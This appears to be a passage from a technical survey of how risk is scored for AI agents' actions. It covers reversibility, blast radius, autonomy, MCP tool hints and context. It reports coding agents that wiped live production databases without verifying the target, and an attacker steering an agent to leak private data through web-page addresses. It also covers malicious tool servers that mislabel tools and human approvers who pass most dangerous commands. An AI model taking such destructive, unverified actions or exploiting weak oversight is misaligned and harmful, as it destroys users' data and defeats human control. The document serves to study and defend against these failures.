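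The dimension closest to blast radius is system reach, the number of systems an agent can get to, which ARC scores separately. An agent with access to twenty systems may change only one record, while an edit to a single file can affect everyone who relies on it. In the insurance study's worked case, changing one file that interprets dates scores 0.50 for blast radius, compared with 0.85 for the migration. A measure of blast radius therefore has to count whatever depends on the objects an agent acts on, as well as the objects themselves.

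Hossain and colleagues' scale conflates the number of people affected with their position outside the organisation. An email to one customer could score 0 because it affects one person, or 3 because the customer is a third party. A company that scores external visibility separately should count only the people. Reading a customer record and emailing the customer then score 0, editing a file for an internal reporting tool scores 1, and the migration scores 2 because it affects every customer of the shop.

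### Data sensitivity

Data sensitivity is how much harm could result if the data an action handles reached the wrong person. ARC distinguishes public or non-sensitive data, internal or confidential data, and data that is regulated or among the organisation's most valuable. Hossain and colleagues use four levels: public (0), internal (1), confidential (2) and restricted (3). Their examples of confidential data include personal details and login credentials, and their examples of restricted data include health records, private keys and "authentication secrets". A password is both a login credential and an authentication secret, so two careful raters could give it different scores.

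External visibility describes who gets to see the result of an action. It is closely related to data sensitivity, but an action can be high on one and low on the other. Reading a medical record inside a clinic involves sensitive data that no outsider sees. A misspelt product description posted on a public website is visible to anyone, but contains no sensitive data.

Reading the shop's customer record scores 2 because the record contains a name and an address, and an email with the same details also scores 2. The internal file scores 1. The migration handles every customer's details but may not disclose them to anyone, so its score depends on what the dimension covers. If it covers all data that an action handles, the migration should score 2, or 3 if the database holds payment cards. If it covers only disclosure, the migration should score low, and the risk of corrupting the data must be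 scored under reversibility and blast radius. Either definition works, but if raters switch between them, their scores won't be comparable.

Pieces of data that are harmless alone can also become sensitive when combined. For example, several months of delivery dates may reveal when a house stands empty. ARC has a separate dimension for this, called aggregation risk. Its top level covers data that an agent combines across sessions or uses to infer something new.

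### External visibility

External visibility is whether people or systems outside the organisation can observe an action or its results. ARC's closest dimension is data egress paths, which has three levels for the routes an agent can use to send data out. From lowest to highest, they are constrained outputs, multiple controlled outputs, and external paths or paths through several tools. If the levels are applied loosely to single actions, the email gets the highest and the other three actions get the lowest.

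People easily confuse visibility with reversibility because restoring a file does not fully undo a change that an outsider has already seen. The two are still separate dimensions. Permanently deleting an internal archive is irreversible, even though nobody outside can see it. A wrong price on a shop's website is visible to outsiders, but the shop can correct it before anyone buys.

Automatic notifications are a borderline case for reversibility. An agent that edits a shared document may trigger a message to an outside partner. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an edit by whether someone can restore the document, and reserve the irreversible category for deliberate delivery. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification would give higher ratings.

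Reading can expose data too. An agent that fetches a web page sends the page's address to an outside server, and an attacker can get the agent to put private data in that address. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule against this on recorded runs. Under this rule, once an agent has read data, any call that could send data out counts as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They could tie a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the rule would have paused all 29 actions. A simpler rule that paused writes but not reads would have paused 18. All 11 extra pauses came from treating web fetches as a way for data to leave. The stricter rule added only nine pauses across 1,209 harmless runs, though all the runs came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

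### Timing

Timing has the least settled meaning of the five dimensions. It can refer to an action's position in a task, how soon its effects begin, or whether those effects build on one another. ARC scores this third meaning as temporal coupling, with levels for isolated actions, chained workflows with possible domino effects, and continuous feedback loops without human involvement.

Xu and colleagues use an action's position in the sequence inconsistently. Their procedure divides the step number by the total number of steps, so later actions score higher, but their rubric gives more weight to earlier irreversible actions. In their worked example, the migration is step nine of ten and should score 0.9 under the procedure, but the calculation uses 0.8. Either direction can be justified, because an early mistake can spread through everything that follows and a late one leaves fewer chances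 to catch it.

The time available to undo an action belongs under reversibility, since it limits whether a repair is possible. Timing is more useful as a separate dimension if it covers how quickly effects begin and spread. For example, a shop has hours to cancel a price change scheduled for midnight but no time to cancel one that takes effect immediately, even if both are equally easy to reverse afterwards.

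The table shows the scores for the four actions. Only the reversibility column uses values that its source gives for actions like these. The other columns apply scales for whole skills and agents to the shop's case, and the blast radius column counts only people.

| Action | Reversibility (insurance, 0–1) | Blast radius (SkillVetBench, 0–3) | Data sensitivity (SkillVetBench, 0–3) | External visibility (ARC egress paths, 1–3) | Timing (ARC temporal coupling, 1–3) |
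|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | 0.00 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit a version-controlled file | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Email a customer | 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Run a migration on a production database | 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The migration scores 2 for timing because every later order will use the converted data. No two columns rank the actions the same way. This is some reason to keep all five dimensions, but four actions are far too few to test whether the dimensions vary independently.

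### Tool hints in the Model Context Protocol

A tool can come with some of this information. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application the agent runs in, called the host, passes the agent's calls to the server. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four optional hints that a server can use to label a tool.

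| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | Related dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False | Reversibility: there is nothing to undo |
| Destructive | Changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | True | Reversibility, loosely |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | None of the five: it shows whether a retry is safe |
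| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | External visibility |

The defaults are cautious, so a host should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive and open to the outside world. Terminology varies across the field. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on rolling back agents' actions, uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, which are "read-only" in MCP's terms.

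The hints match the running examples only roughly. Reading a customer record is read-only. A server could truthfully label an email tool non-destructive, because sending an email deletes nothing, even though nobody can unsend it. Only the open-world hint would signal a problem. The migration is destructive, but so is overwriting a version-controlled file, and no hint records whether a backup exists. No hint covers blast radius or data sensitivity either.

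Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five classes and compared the results with their own draft labels. The classes differed for 118 of 481 tools. The class derived from the hints was stricter for 85 of these and laxer for 33. No combination of hints could produce the compensable class. The draft labels are unvalidated judgements, so the disagreements don't show how often the hints are wrong.

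A fixed label also can't describe a tool whose effect depends on the request, such as a database tool that can look up one order or delete the whole table. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists hints that change from call to call as an open question. It also lists several draft proposals for new hints. The four existing hints date from March 2025 and have changed little. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them in the version of 28 July 2026, and neither does the list of changes drafted since.

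Hosts must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for Java programmers, warns that applications should never decide how to use tools based on hints from untrusted servers. Even an accurate hint doesn't restrict what a tool can do, so a company that needs to be certain a tool cannot send data out has to restrict the tool's network access.

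*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no hints, and that every server labelled either all of its tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found the destructive hint on 65.8% of 98,291 tools. But the hint means nothing for a read-only tool, so only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful value, and 3.1% were labelled destructive.

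By default, the destructive hint made no difference in 39 of the 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits examined in *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-two had no approval step, and most of the others asked for the user's approval regardless of the hint.

The hints could still prevent many destructive tools from running without approval if hosts followed the cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the 41 hosts and found that in 74.9% of the pairs, the tool would run without any enforced approval. If every host asked before using any tool that lacked a read-only or non-destructive label, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that are wrongly labelled as safe. Users would also be interrupted more often. Among sampled tools that were not destructive, the share of pairs in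 which the host or server asks first would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%.

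## Dimensions that describe the agent and its supervision

An email to a customer has the same effects whichever agent sends it, but the agent and the people supervising it affect how likely the email is to be wrong and how likely someone is to catch the mistake in time. Many frameworks therefore also score the agent itself.

### The ten factors in AIVSS

OWASP scores each of the ten AIVSS factors 0 if the characteristic is absent from the agent, 0.5 if it is limited, and 1 if it is fully present. The last column below summarises the dangers OWASP associates with each factor.

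| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Expected effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in test or non-critical settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems | Errors take effect before anyone can stop them |
| Tool privilege | Read-only tools or no outside access | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account | A mistake or an attacker can reach more |
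| Natural language | Only structured inputs steer the agent | Language is for searches and answers, not actions | Written prompts directly drive plans and tool use | Planted text can redirect the agent |
| Use of context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | False signals can trigger harmful actions |
| Non-determinism | The same input always gives the same action | Limited variation, strict safeguards | High variation, weak safeguards | A flaw may appear only sometimes, so tests can miss it |
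| Opacity | Full record of decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | Mistakes and attacks are harder to find and explain |
| Persistence of memory | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | Planted falsehoods or leftover credentials affect later work |
| Changeable identity | One fixed account | Limited switches, such as one role per tool | Takes on new roles while running | The agent can gain excessive permissions, and its actions are harder to attribute |
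| Links to other agents | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex network | Errors spread from agent to agent |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | The agent can remove its own limits |

"Use of context" here means the signals an agent responds to, not the circumstances that change an action's risk.

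The rubric is easy to apply at the extremes but harder in between. Suppose the online shop's agent emails customers by itself but waits for approval before running a migration. It could score 0.5 for autonomy because emails are not critical, or 1 because it acts alone on a live system. The autonomy factor also partly measures where the agent works, because an unsupervised agent scores 0.5 in a test environment and 1 in production.

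Two of the zero scores can be misleading. Read-only tools score 0, but an agent can leak data by fetching a web page. Deterministic systems also score 0, but they can still be unreliable, as when a script deletes the wrong record every time.

In its worked cases, OWASP scores the factors for a particular flaw, not for the agent in general. In one case, an agent loads a sabotaged software library, and the natural language factor scores 0 because the attack doesn't use prompts. The same agent could score 1 on that factor for a flaw that is exploited through prompts.

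OWASP calls agents' capabilities a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but its ten factors add to risk in different ways. Natural language and non-determinism mostly affect how likely something is to go wrong. Tool privilege and links to other agents affect how far the damage can spread, so they overlap with blast radius. Autonomy and opacity affect whether anyone catches a mistake, and memory affects how long the mistake's influence lasts. OWASP's formula counts all ten factors equally, although OWASP names autonomy as a main driver of six of its ten core risks and self-modification as a main driver of only two.

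IMDA sorts similar factors by whether they affect likelihood or impact. Autonomy and system complexity come under likelihood, while access to sensitive data and the scope of the agent's actions come under impact. Access to external systems comes under both, because attackers can use it to get in and data can leak out through it. IMDA treats persistent memory as increasing the risk of access to sensitive data, since the agent can store the data and reveal it in a later session.

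Products differ widely on several of these factors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agent products using public information. Ten show users a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reach their limit. Six make their web requests look as if they come from an ordinary person's browser. AIVSS's identity factor doesn't cover this, because it concerns the agent's permissions and not whether outsiders can recognise the agent.

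### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps | The agent acts only on request or with approval |
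| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work | The user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for advice and preferences | The user can pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | The user approves or rejects |
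| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

To show that autonomy can vary independently, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels. The model, tools and computer stay the same, as does the request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. At level 5, it simply delivers the report.

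Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer could make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let an agent that can only use a calculator run all day without supervision. They call the range of things an agent can do its "agency", which is close to IMDA's "action-space".

Existing products support this separation. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a single chat product can operate at level 1 in ordinary conversation and at levels 3 to 5 in a "deep research" mode. On business platforms, the user is closely involved while designing an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, starting work whenever an email arrives or a database changes. Browser agents generally operate at levels 4 and 5, and two of the five in the survey gave users no easy way to intervene during a task.

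Capability is harder to keep out of a measurement of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually increasing the user's involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. But a more capable model would need less help and so get a higher level, even if the developer hadn't changed when the agent consults its user.

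### Component, multiplier or separate axis

Frameworks differ in how they relate autonomy to risk. ARC and AURA treat autonomy as one dimension among several. The Cloud Security Alliance and Huang multiply other scores by it. Anthropic scores autonomy and risk separately and plots one against the other.

Breaking down the expected loss from an action helps to compare these approaches:

expected loss = chance of an error × chance that nobody catches it × damage

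Supervision mainly affects the middle term. Suppose that one migration script in 100 is faulty and that running a faulty script costs the shop $20,000. Without supervision, the expected loss is $200 per migration. If a reviewer catches 60% of faulty scripts, the expected loss falls to $80. But a faulty script that gets past the reviewer still costs $20,000, because autonomy changes the chance that an error goes uncaught but not how much damage the error does.

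Adding autonomy to a risk score can make a harmless action look risky, which is a reason to multiply by it instead. Suppose the shop's agent checks whether the website is running, an action that scores 0 for every effect but 10 for autonomy because nobody supervises the agent. Adding autonomy with a weight of 0.3 gives the check a total of 3.0, enough to trigger an automatic review under the shop's thresholds. Multiplying by autonomy gives 0. But if autonomy is 0 whenever a person approves an action, multiplying also gives an approved migration a total of 0, even though reviewers can miss problems.

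Autonomy can affect the other terms too. IMDA expects an agent that chooses its own steps to make more errors than one that follows a set procedure, because its behaviour is less predictable. Over a long run, an unsupervised agent can also do more damage. It might email a wrong price to 500 customers before anyone notices, while a supervised agent might email it to only one. Because the total harm grows even though the harm from each email stays the same, the case for keeping autonomy separate from severity is stronger for single actions than for whole runs.

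Some of the disagreement comes from using "autonomy" to mean both how much an agent decides for itself and how closely people supervise it. For example, an agent that follows a fixed procedure every night while nobody is watching is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and it scores 1 on AIVSS's autonomy factor if it changes a production system. Under IMDA's description, its detailed instructions suggest low autonomy, but the lack of human involvement suggests high autonomy. A company can avoid this confusion by scoring the two properties separately.

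Scoring both autonomy and "lack of human oversight" can count the same fact twice, as scoring both privacy and data sensitivity did for the shop.

The same can happen in AIVSS. An approval step lowers the autonomy factor, but an assessor might also count it as a mitigation, which reduces the whole score. For example, a hypothetical flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, in an agent whose ten factors add up to 6, scores 8.3 with OWASP's default settings. Requiring approval for every action lowers the autonomy factor from 1 to 0 and the score from 8.3 to 7.9. If the assessor also counts the approval step as a strong mitigation, which OWASP's definition does not rule out, the score falls to 5.3 and the flaw moves from the high band to the medium one.

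### Anthropic's study of agents in use

In its February 2026 study of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic had Claude rate each call for autonomy as well as risk, again from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. It published these examples of clusters with high risk or high autonomy:

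| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire-safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Testing security by stealing credentials and gaining privileges | 3.3 | 8.3 |
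| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitoring email and flagging urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Some clusters of actions are high in risk but low in autonomy, such as moving sodium under close direction. Others are high in autonomy but nearly harmless, such as an independent system check. These clusters are extremes, so they don't show how closely the two scores are related overall. Some of the separation also comes from the definitions, since the risk scale covers only the consequences of a mistake and not its likelihood. Across all the clusters, Anthropic found few that were high on both scales.

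Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, looked irreversible.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Even when a human is involved, they may not have approved the action.

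Humans were also involved less often in harder tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Agents may therefore get the least supervision on the tasks where they are most likely to make mistakes. This would make it hard to isolate the effect of autonomy in records of real use.

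The study is also limited to Anthropic's customers, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Because Anthropic sampled isolated calls, agents that take many steps are overrepresented, and the study could not show whether a person reviewed the result later. Claude made the ratings, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. Some actions were probably simulated. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. It recommends using the scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

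### How users change an agent's autonomy

Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. This suggests they had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

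The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth. If capability alone determined autonomy, new models would presumably have caused jumps. This supports the separation of autonomy from capability that Feng and colleagues propose, but it also means that developers aren't the only ones who set autonomy. Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product.

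Later evidence suggests that formal approval can overstate how much supervision an agent gets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their requests. Only 13.6% rejected it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default in place of manual approval.

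If the shop's reviewer caught only 13.6% of faulty migration scripts, the expected loss would fall from $200 to about $173, not to $80. The agent would still score 0 for autonomy under AIVSS because a person approves every action. An agent with only the automatic check would score 1 in production, and the check could lower its total only as a mitigation. Feng and colleagues similarly say of their own levels that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if a user can start a dangerous task with a simple approval.

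### Measuring autonomy from code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) estimated autonomy by reading agents' source code instead of running them. They gave ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, a lower, middle or higher level on each of five attributes. The two impact attributes are what actions the agent can take and what environment it runs in. The three oversight attributes are whether there is a limit on how long agents can interact, whether they consult a person, and whether users can see what the agents are doing.

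Much of the evidence comes from specific configuration settings. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", which makes the agent ask for input after every step, "terminate", which makes it ask only about when to stop, or "never". Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs in a container, an enclosed environment that protects the rest of the computer.

Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy level for never consulting a person, and eight got it for being able to run arbitrary code. The same application could score high on one attribute and low on another, which a single autonomy score would hide. GPT-Academic had the highest level for both actions and environment but always consulted its user, while AutoTx never consulted anyone but used preset tools in a protected environment. Because Cihon and colleagues include impact in autonomy, a company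 that combined their score with separate scores for tool privilege or blast radius would count some facts twice.

Code inspection takes little effort and can identify dangerous settings before an agent does any harm. In one application, Composio, the developers had consistently overridden the default that runs code inside a container. But the settings don't capture everything that matters about supervision. An application may involve its user in one part while other agents work unsupervised in the background. Cihon and colleagues note that it is also unclear how to compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several searches. Inspecting the code also can't show whether the person approving an action reads the request.

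### Properties that change from call to call

Most factors that describe an agent and its supervision include both properties that developers fix before the agent runs and properties that can change with each action.

| Property | Usually fixed at design time | Can change from call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Which kinds of action need approval | Whether this action needs it, and how carefully the approver looks |
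| Tool privilege | Which tools the agent has | Which tool it uses, and on what |
| Memory | Whether memory lasts between sessions | What the memory contains |
| Identity | Which roles the agent may take on | Which role it is using |
| Links to other agents | Which agents it may contact | Which agents influenced this action |
| Self-modification | What the agent may change | What it has already changed |

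According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, some browser agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying, so they have high autonomy while comparing prices and much lower autonomy when buying something. Supervision can also weaken during a session even if no settings change. In an Anthropic experiment, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

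Fixed properties, such as governance principles, belong in the review that approves the agent. The score for each action can then cover properties that change, such as the role the agent is using or whether someone will check the result.

An assessment of an agent's fixed properties is valid only until the design changes. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after a change such as adding a tool that can edit a database. An agent that can add tools to itself could invalidate its own certificate during a task.

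## How the circumstances of an action enter its score

The shop's migration script scores 8.3 on the live database and 1.0 on a test copy, and the only difference between the two runs may be the address that the agent gives the tool. In late July 2026, a developer's coding agent made a mistake with such an address while repairing a website's database with a tool called Prisma. It ran a command that normally just compares two versions of a database's structure by rebuilding the structure in a scratch copy, the "shadow database". According to Prisma, the company behind the tool, every run starts by wiping this copy without asking for confirmation. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the command reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and their reviews.

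Scoring this command by its name would not have revealed the danger. Asking the agent would not have helped either, because it had mistaken the live database for a disposable one.

Even "live" is a rough label, because live systems differ in how much harm a mistake does. The website was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources. The same mistake on a busy shop's website would do far more damage. Xu and colleagues describe the same model as harmless in a test environment, costly in a software company's production migration and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow.

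### Condition, separate item or multiplier

A company can let context change the score on each dimension, treat context as a separate dimension, or multiply the total score by a factor that depends on context. The table applies all three methods to invented cases at the online shop. The separate dimension, "live system", has a weight of 0.2, and the other weights shrink by a fifth. An action scores 10 on this dimension if it affects a live system and 0 if it affects a test system. The multiplier is 1 for a live system and 0.1 for a test system.

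| Action | Context changes each score | Context as a separate dimension | Context as a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration on the live database | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Migration on a test copy with made-up customers | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Migration on a test copy with real customer data | 2.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Email to a real customer, sent from a test system | 5.8 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The separate dimension works badly for the harmless test run, which still scores 6.6 because the other three scores describe the live database. The dimension also adds 2 points to every action on a live system, so reading a customer record rises from 1.9 to 3.5 and needs an automatic check.

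The multiplier works for the made-up customers but not for the email. The customer receives the same message whichever system sends it, yet the multiplier lowers the total to 0.6, so the email goes out unchecked. A multiplier suits a circumstance that changes every kind of harm in the same proportion, such as the chance that the agent makes a mistake. Whether a system is live affects only some dimensions, so it is better to rescore each dimension with that fact in mind, although this takes more work.

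Whether a circumstance counts as context or as a dimension is partly a matter of convention. *AURA-Eval* counts only the harmfulness of an action's direct output as a property of the action. It treats scale, reversibility, oversight, the vulnerability of whoever is affected and the dependence of other systems as conditions under which the agent acts. In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the computer is running either video-editing software or an intensive-care monitor. Most of the frameworks compared earlier would record that difference as blast radius or severity. Either label works if the difference enters the score only once.

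### Weighted contexts in AURA

In AURA, Satta Chiris and Mishra first have a language model read a description of the action and extract its contexts. The system then scores each context from 0 to 1 on every dimension that applies to it. Within a dimension, each context has a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The dimension's score is therefore a weighted average:

dimension score = Σ (context weight × score in that context)

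These averages then feed into the total for the action.

In the sign-up example, the agent's description of its action lists an untrusted domain, the evening and an unverified user. Satta Chiris and Mishra don't give the context scores behind their result, so these figures are invented. Suppose the untrusted domain is the only context for privacy and scores 0.9. The language model then adds "evening", which scores 0.1 because the time of day hardly matters to privacy. If the two contexts have equal weight, the privacy score falls to 0.5, although the domain is no more trustworthy than before.

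More harmless details lower the score further. With four such details at 0.1 each, the privacy score falls to 0.26. If the same happened on every dimension, the action would score 26 out of 100 overall and go ahead automatically under AURA's sample cut-offs. So a language model that describes situations at length would produce lower risk scores than one that describes them briefly.

AURA has some protection against this dilution. The language model can leave "evening" out of the privacy dimension or give it a small weight. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly risk is spread, and advise a targeted review when the total is low but one or two contexts are dangerous. Their optional concentration measure, which runs from 0 to 100, is 80 for one context at 0.9 and another at 0.1, but only 64 when there are four harmless contexts. The warning therefore weakens as the dilution gets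 worse.

Averaging also fails when facts are more dangerous together than apart, because an average can never exceed the highest score in it. In April 2026, a coding agent at the startup PocketOS was working in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it deleted the company's live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company's backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one call erased both. Backups normally make a deletion less serious, so averaging in a low score for "backups exist" would have made this deletion look safer.

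Averaging does suit situations that cannot occur together. Suppose a company is assessing its sign-up agent before launch and expects nine in ten forms to be on trusted sites, scoring 0.1, and the rest on untrusted sites, scoring 0.9. The average, 0.18, fairly describes the agent's typical form. But once the agent has reached an untrusted site, the relevant score is 0.9. AURA offers assessments before deployment and during operation, and uses the same formula for both.

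### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to take the highest context score in each dimension. Adding "evening" then leaves privacy at 0.9. But the maximum ignores facts that reduce risk, such as a backup stored elsewhere, and it still can't represent dangerous combinations. A longer list can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a language model that lists too many facts would now cause too many reviews.

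When several facts hold at once, a better fix is to score each dimension once, given all the facts together. For example, the rater would judge "deletes live data whose backups are on the same volume" as one situation. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, far too many to score in advance, but a rater needs to judge only the one that has arisen. Unlike AURA's separate scores, a single judgement doesn't show which fact most affected the result. The rater can recover some of that information by changing one fact and scoring again, as *AURA-Eval* does when it varies one condition at a time.

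When the facts are uncertain, a company can score each complete situation and weight the scores by probability. If there is a 20% chance that a database is live, the migration's expected score is 0.2 × 8.3 + 0.8 × 1.0, or about 2.5. Under the shop's thresholds, the migration would then run unattended, and the chance would have to reach 27% to trigger even an automatic check. Finding out which database it is usually takes little effort, so a company should do that before relying on the average. Ticong's (2026) headline, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, describes what happened at PocketOS when the agent did not check.

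### How other frameworks enter context

CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, lets an organisation replace values in a published score. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a flaw that attackers can exploit over a network scores 9.3. Placing the affected system behind a firewall changes one value and lowers the score to 8.7. With many protections in place and no reported attacks, the same flaw can fall to 0.1. Because the new value replaces the old one, recording an irrelevant fact doesn't dilute the score.

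The organisation can also state how much it needs a system's data to stay secret, accurate and available. FIRST's guide gives the example of a screen that shows a staff canteen's menu. All three needs are low, since the menu is public and employees can ask the canteen staff what is for lunch.

CVSS uses the worst case when an organisation doesn't state its needs, but if the organisation leaves a replacement value blank, the calculation keeps the vendor's value, which may be too mild. FIRST gives the example of a product that normally requires high privileges for a certain function. If an organisation installs it and grants administrator rights without checking who the user is, the vendor's score understates the danger there until someone corrects it.

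Xu and colleagues use fixed rules in which a customer profile affects the irreversibility and blast radius of each action. They include the value of the customer's assets later, when they estimate the size of a loss. Because the rules are written down, an auditor can see how a customer's circumstances changed the result.

ARC, which rates whole agents, handles context mainly through reassessment. Liu and colleagues tell users to repeat the rating when an agent's capabilities, tools, integrations, data access or deployment context change. For example, their typical knowledge assistant is in the middle tier, but one that remembers users across sessions and works with regulated data is in the highest. They acknowledge that a rating describes an agent at one point in time and can miss gradual drift. An agent that uses the wrong address wouldn't trigger a reassessment, because nobody has decided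 to change anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also sorts whole agents by risk, and one of its four axes is the agent's "operational design domain", the conditions the agent is meant to work in.

Context can also trigger a rule without entering a score. Prisma (2025) added a check that detects when a coding agent is running the tool and asks for explicit confirmation before commands such as a forced database reset. The agent that erased its database in July 2026 used the comparison command instead. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announced that Prisma 8 goes further and has no reset command or shadow database.

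### Who chooses the contexts

All these methods depend on a person or system detecting the relevant facts. The people and systems that can do this have information about different parts of the situation.

| Who chooses | Can usually see | Cannot usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the tool | What a command does, including hidden steps such as wiping a shadow database | Which of a customer's databases are live and what they are worth |
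| Organisation that deploys the agent | Its live systems, backups and obligations to customers | Each call in advance, or systems missing from its records |
| Reviewer of one action | The request, and unwritten facts such as a sale that starts tomorrow | Details that the approval screen leaves out |
| Language model | The task, the conversation and the files it has read | Facts outside its input, such as everything a password gives access to |

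FIRST leaves environmental values to the organisation using a product because vendors may not know how customers deploy it. The US vulnerability database NVD also publishes assessments without environmental values. Organisations often don't supply them either, because doing so takes time and requires good records of their own systems. In its guide, FIRST recommends starting from an inventory of those systems but acknowledges that such inventories are rarely complete or up to date. It also advises checking that a protection works before lowering a score because of it.

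A language model can read the details of every call, which no organisation could do by hand, but the decisive fact may be missing from what it has read. At the software company Wisp, an agent ran a Prisma command that did not show which database it would reach. The agent had picked up the login details for a live database from a settings file. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* concludes that without this file, the same command would have run on a local database and done no damage.

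Models also often fail to adjust to a circumstance they can see. *AURA-Eval* gave 20 models partly completed tasks and asked for the next step. When it rewrote tasks so that nobody could review the action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. The models were choosing actions, not scoring them, so the figure doesn't measure how well they would extract contexts for AURA. But it is a reason not to have the agent that is about to act extract those contexts.

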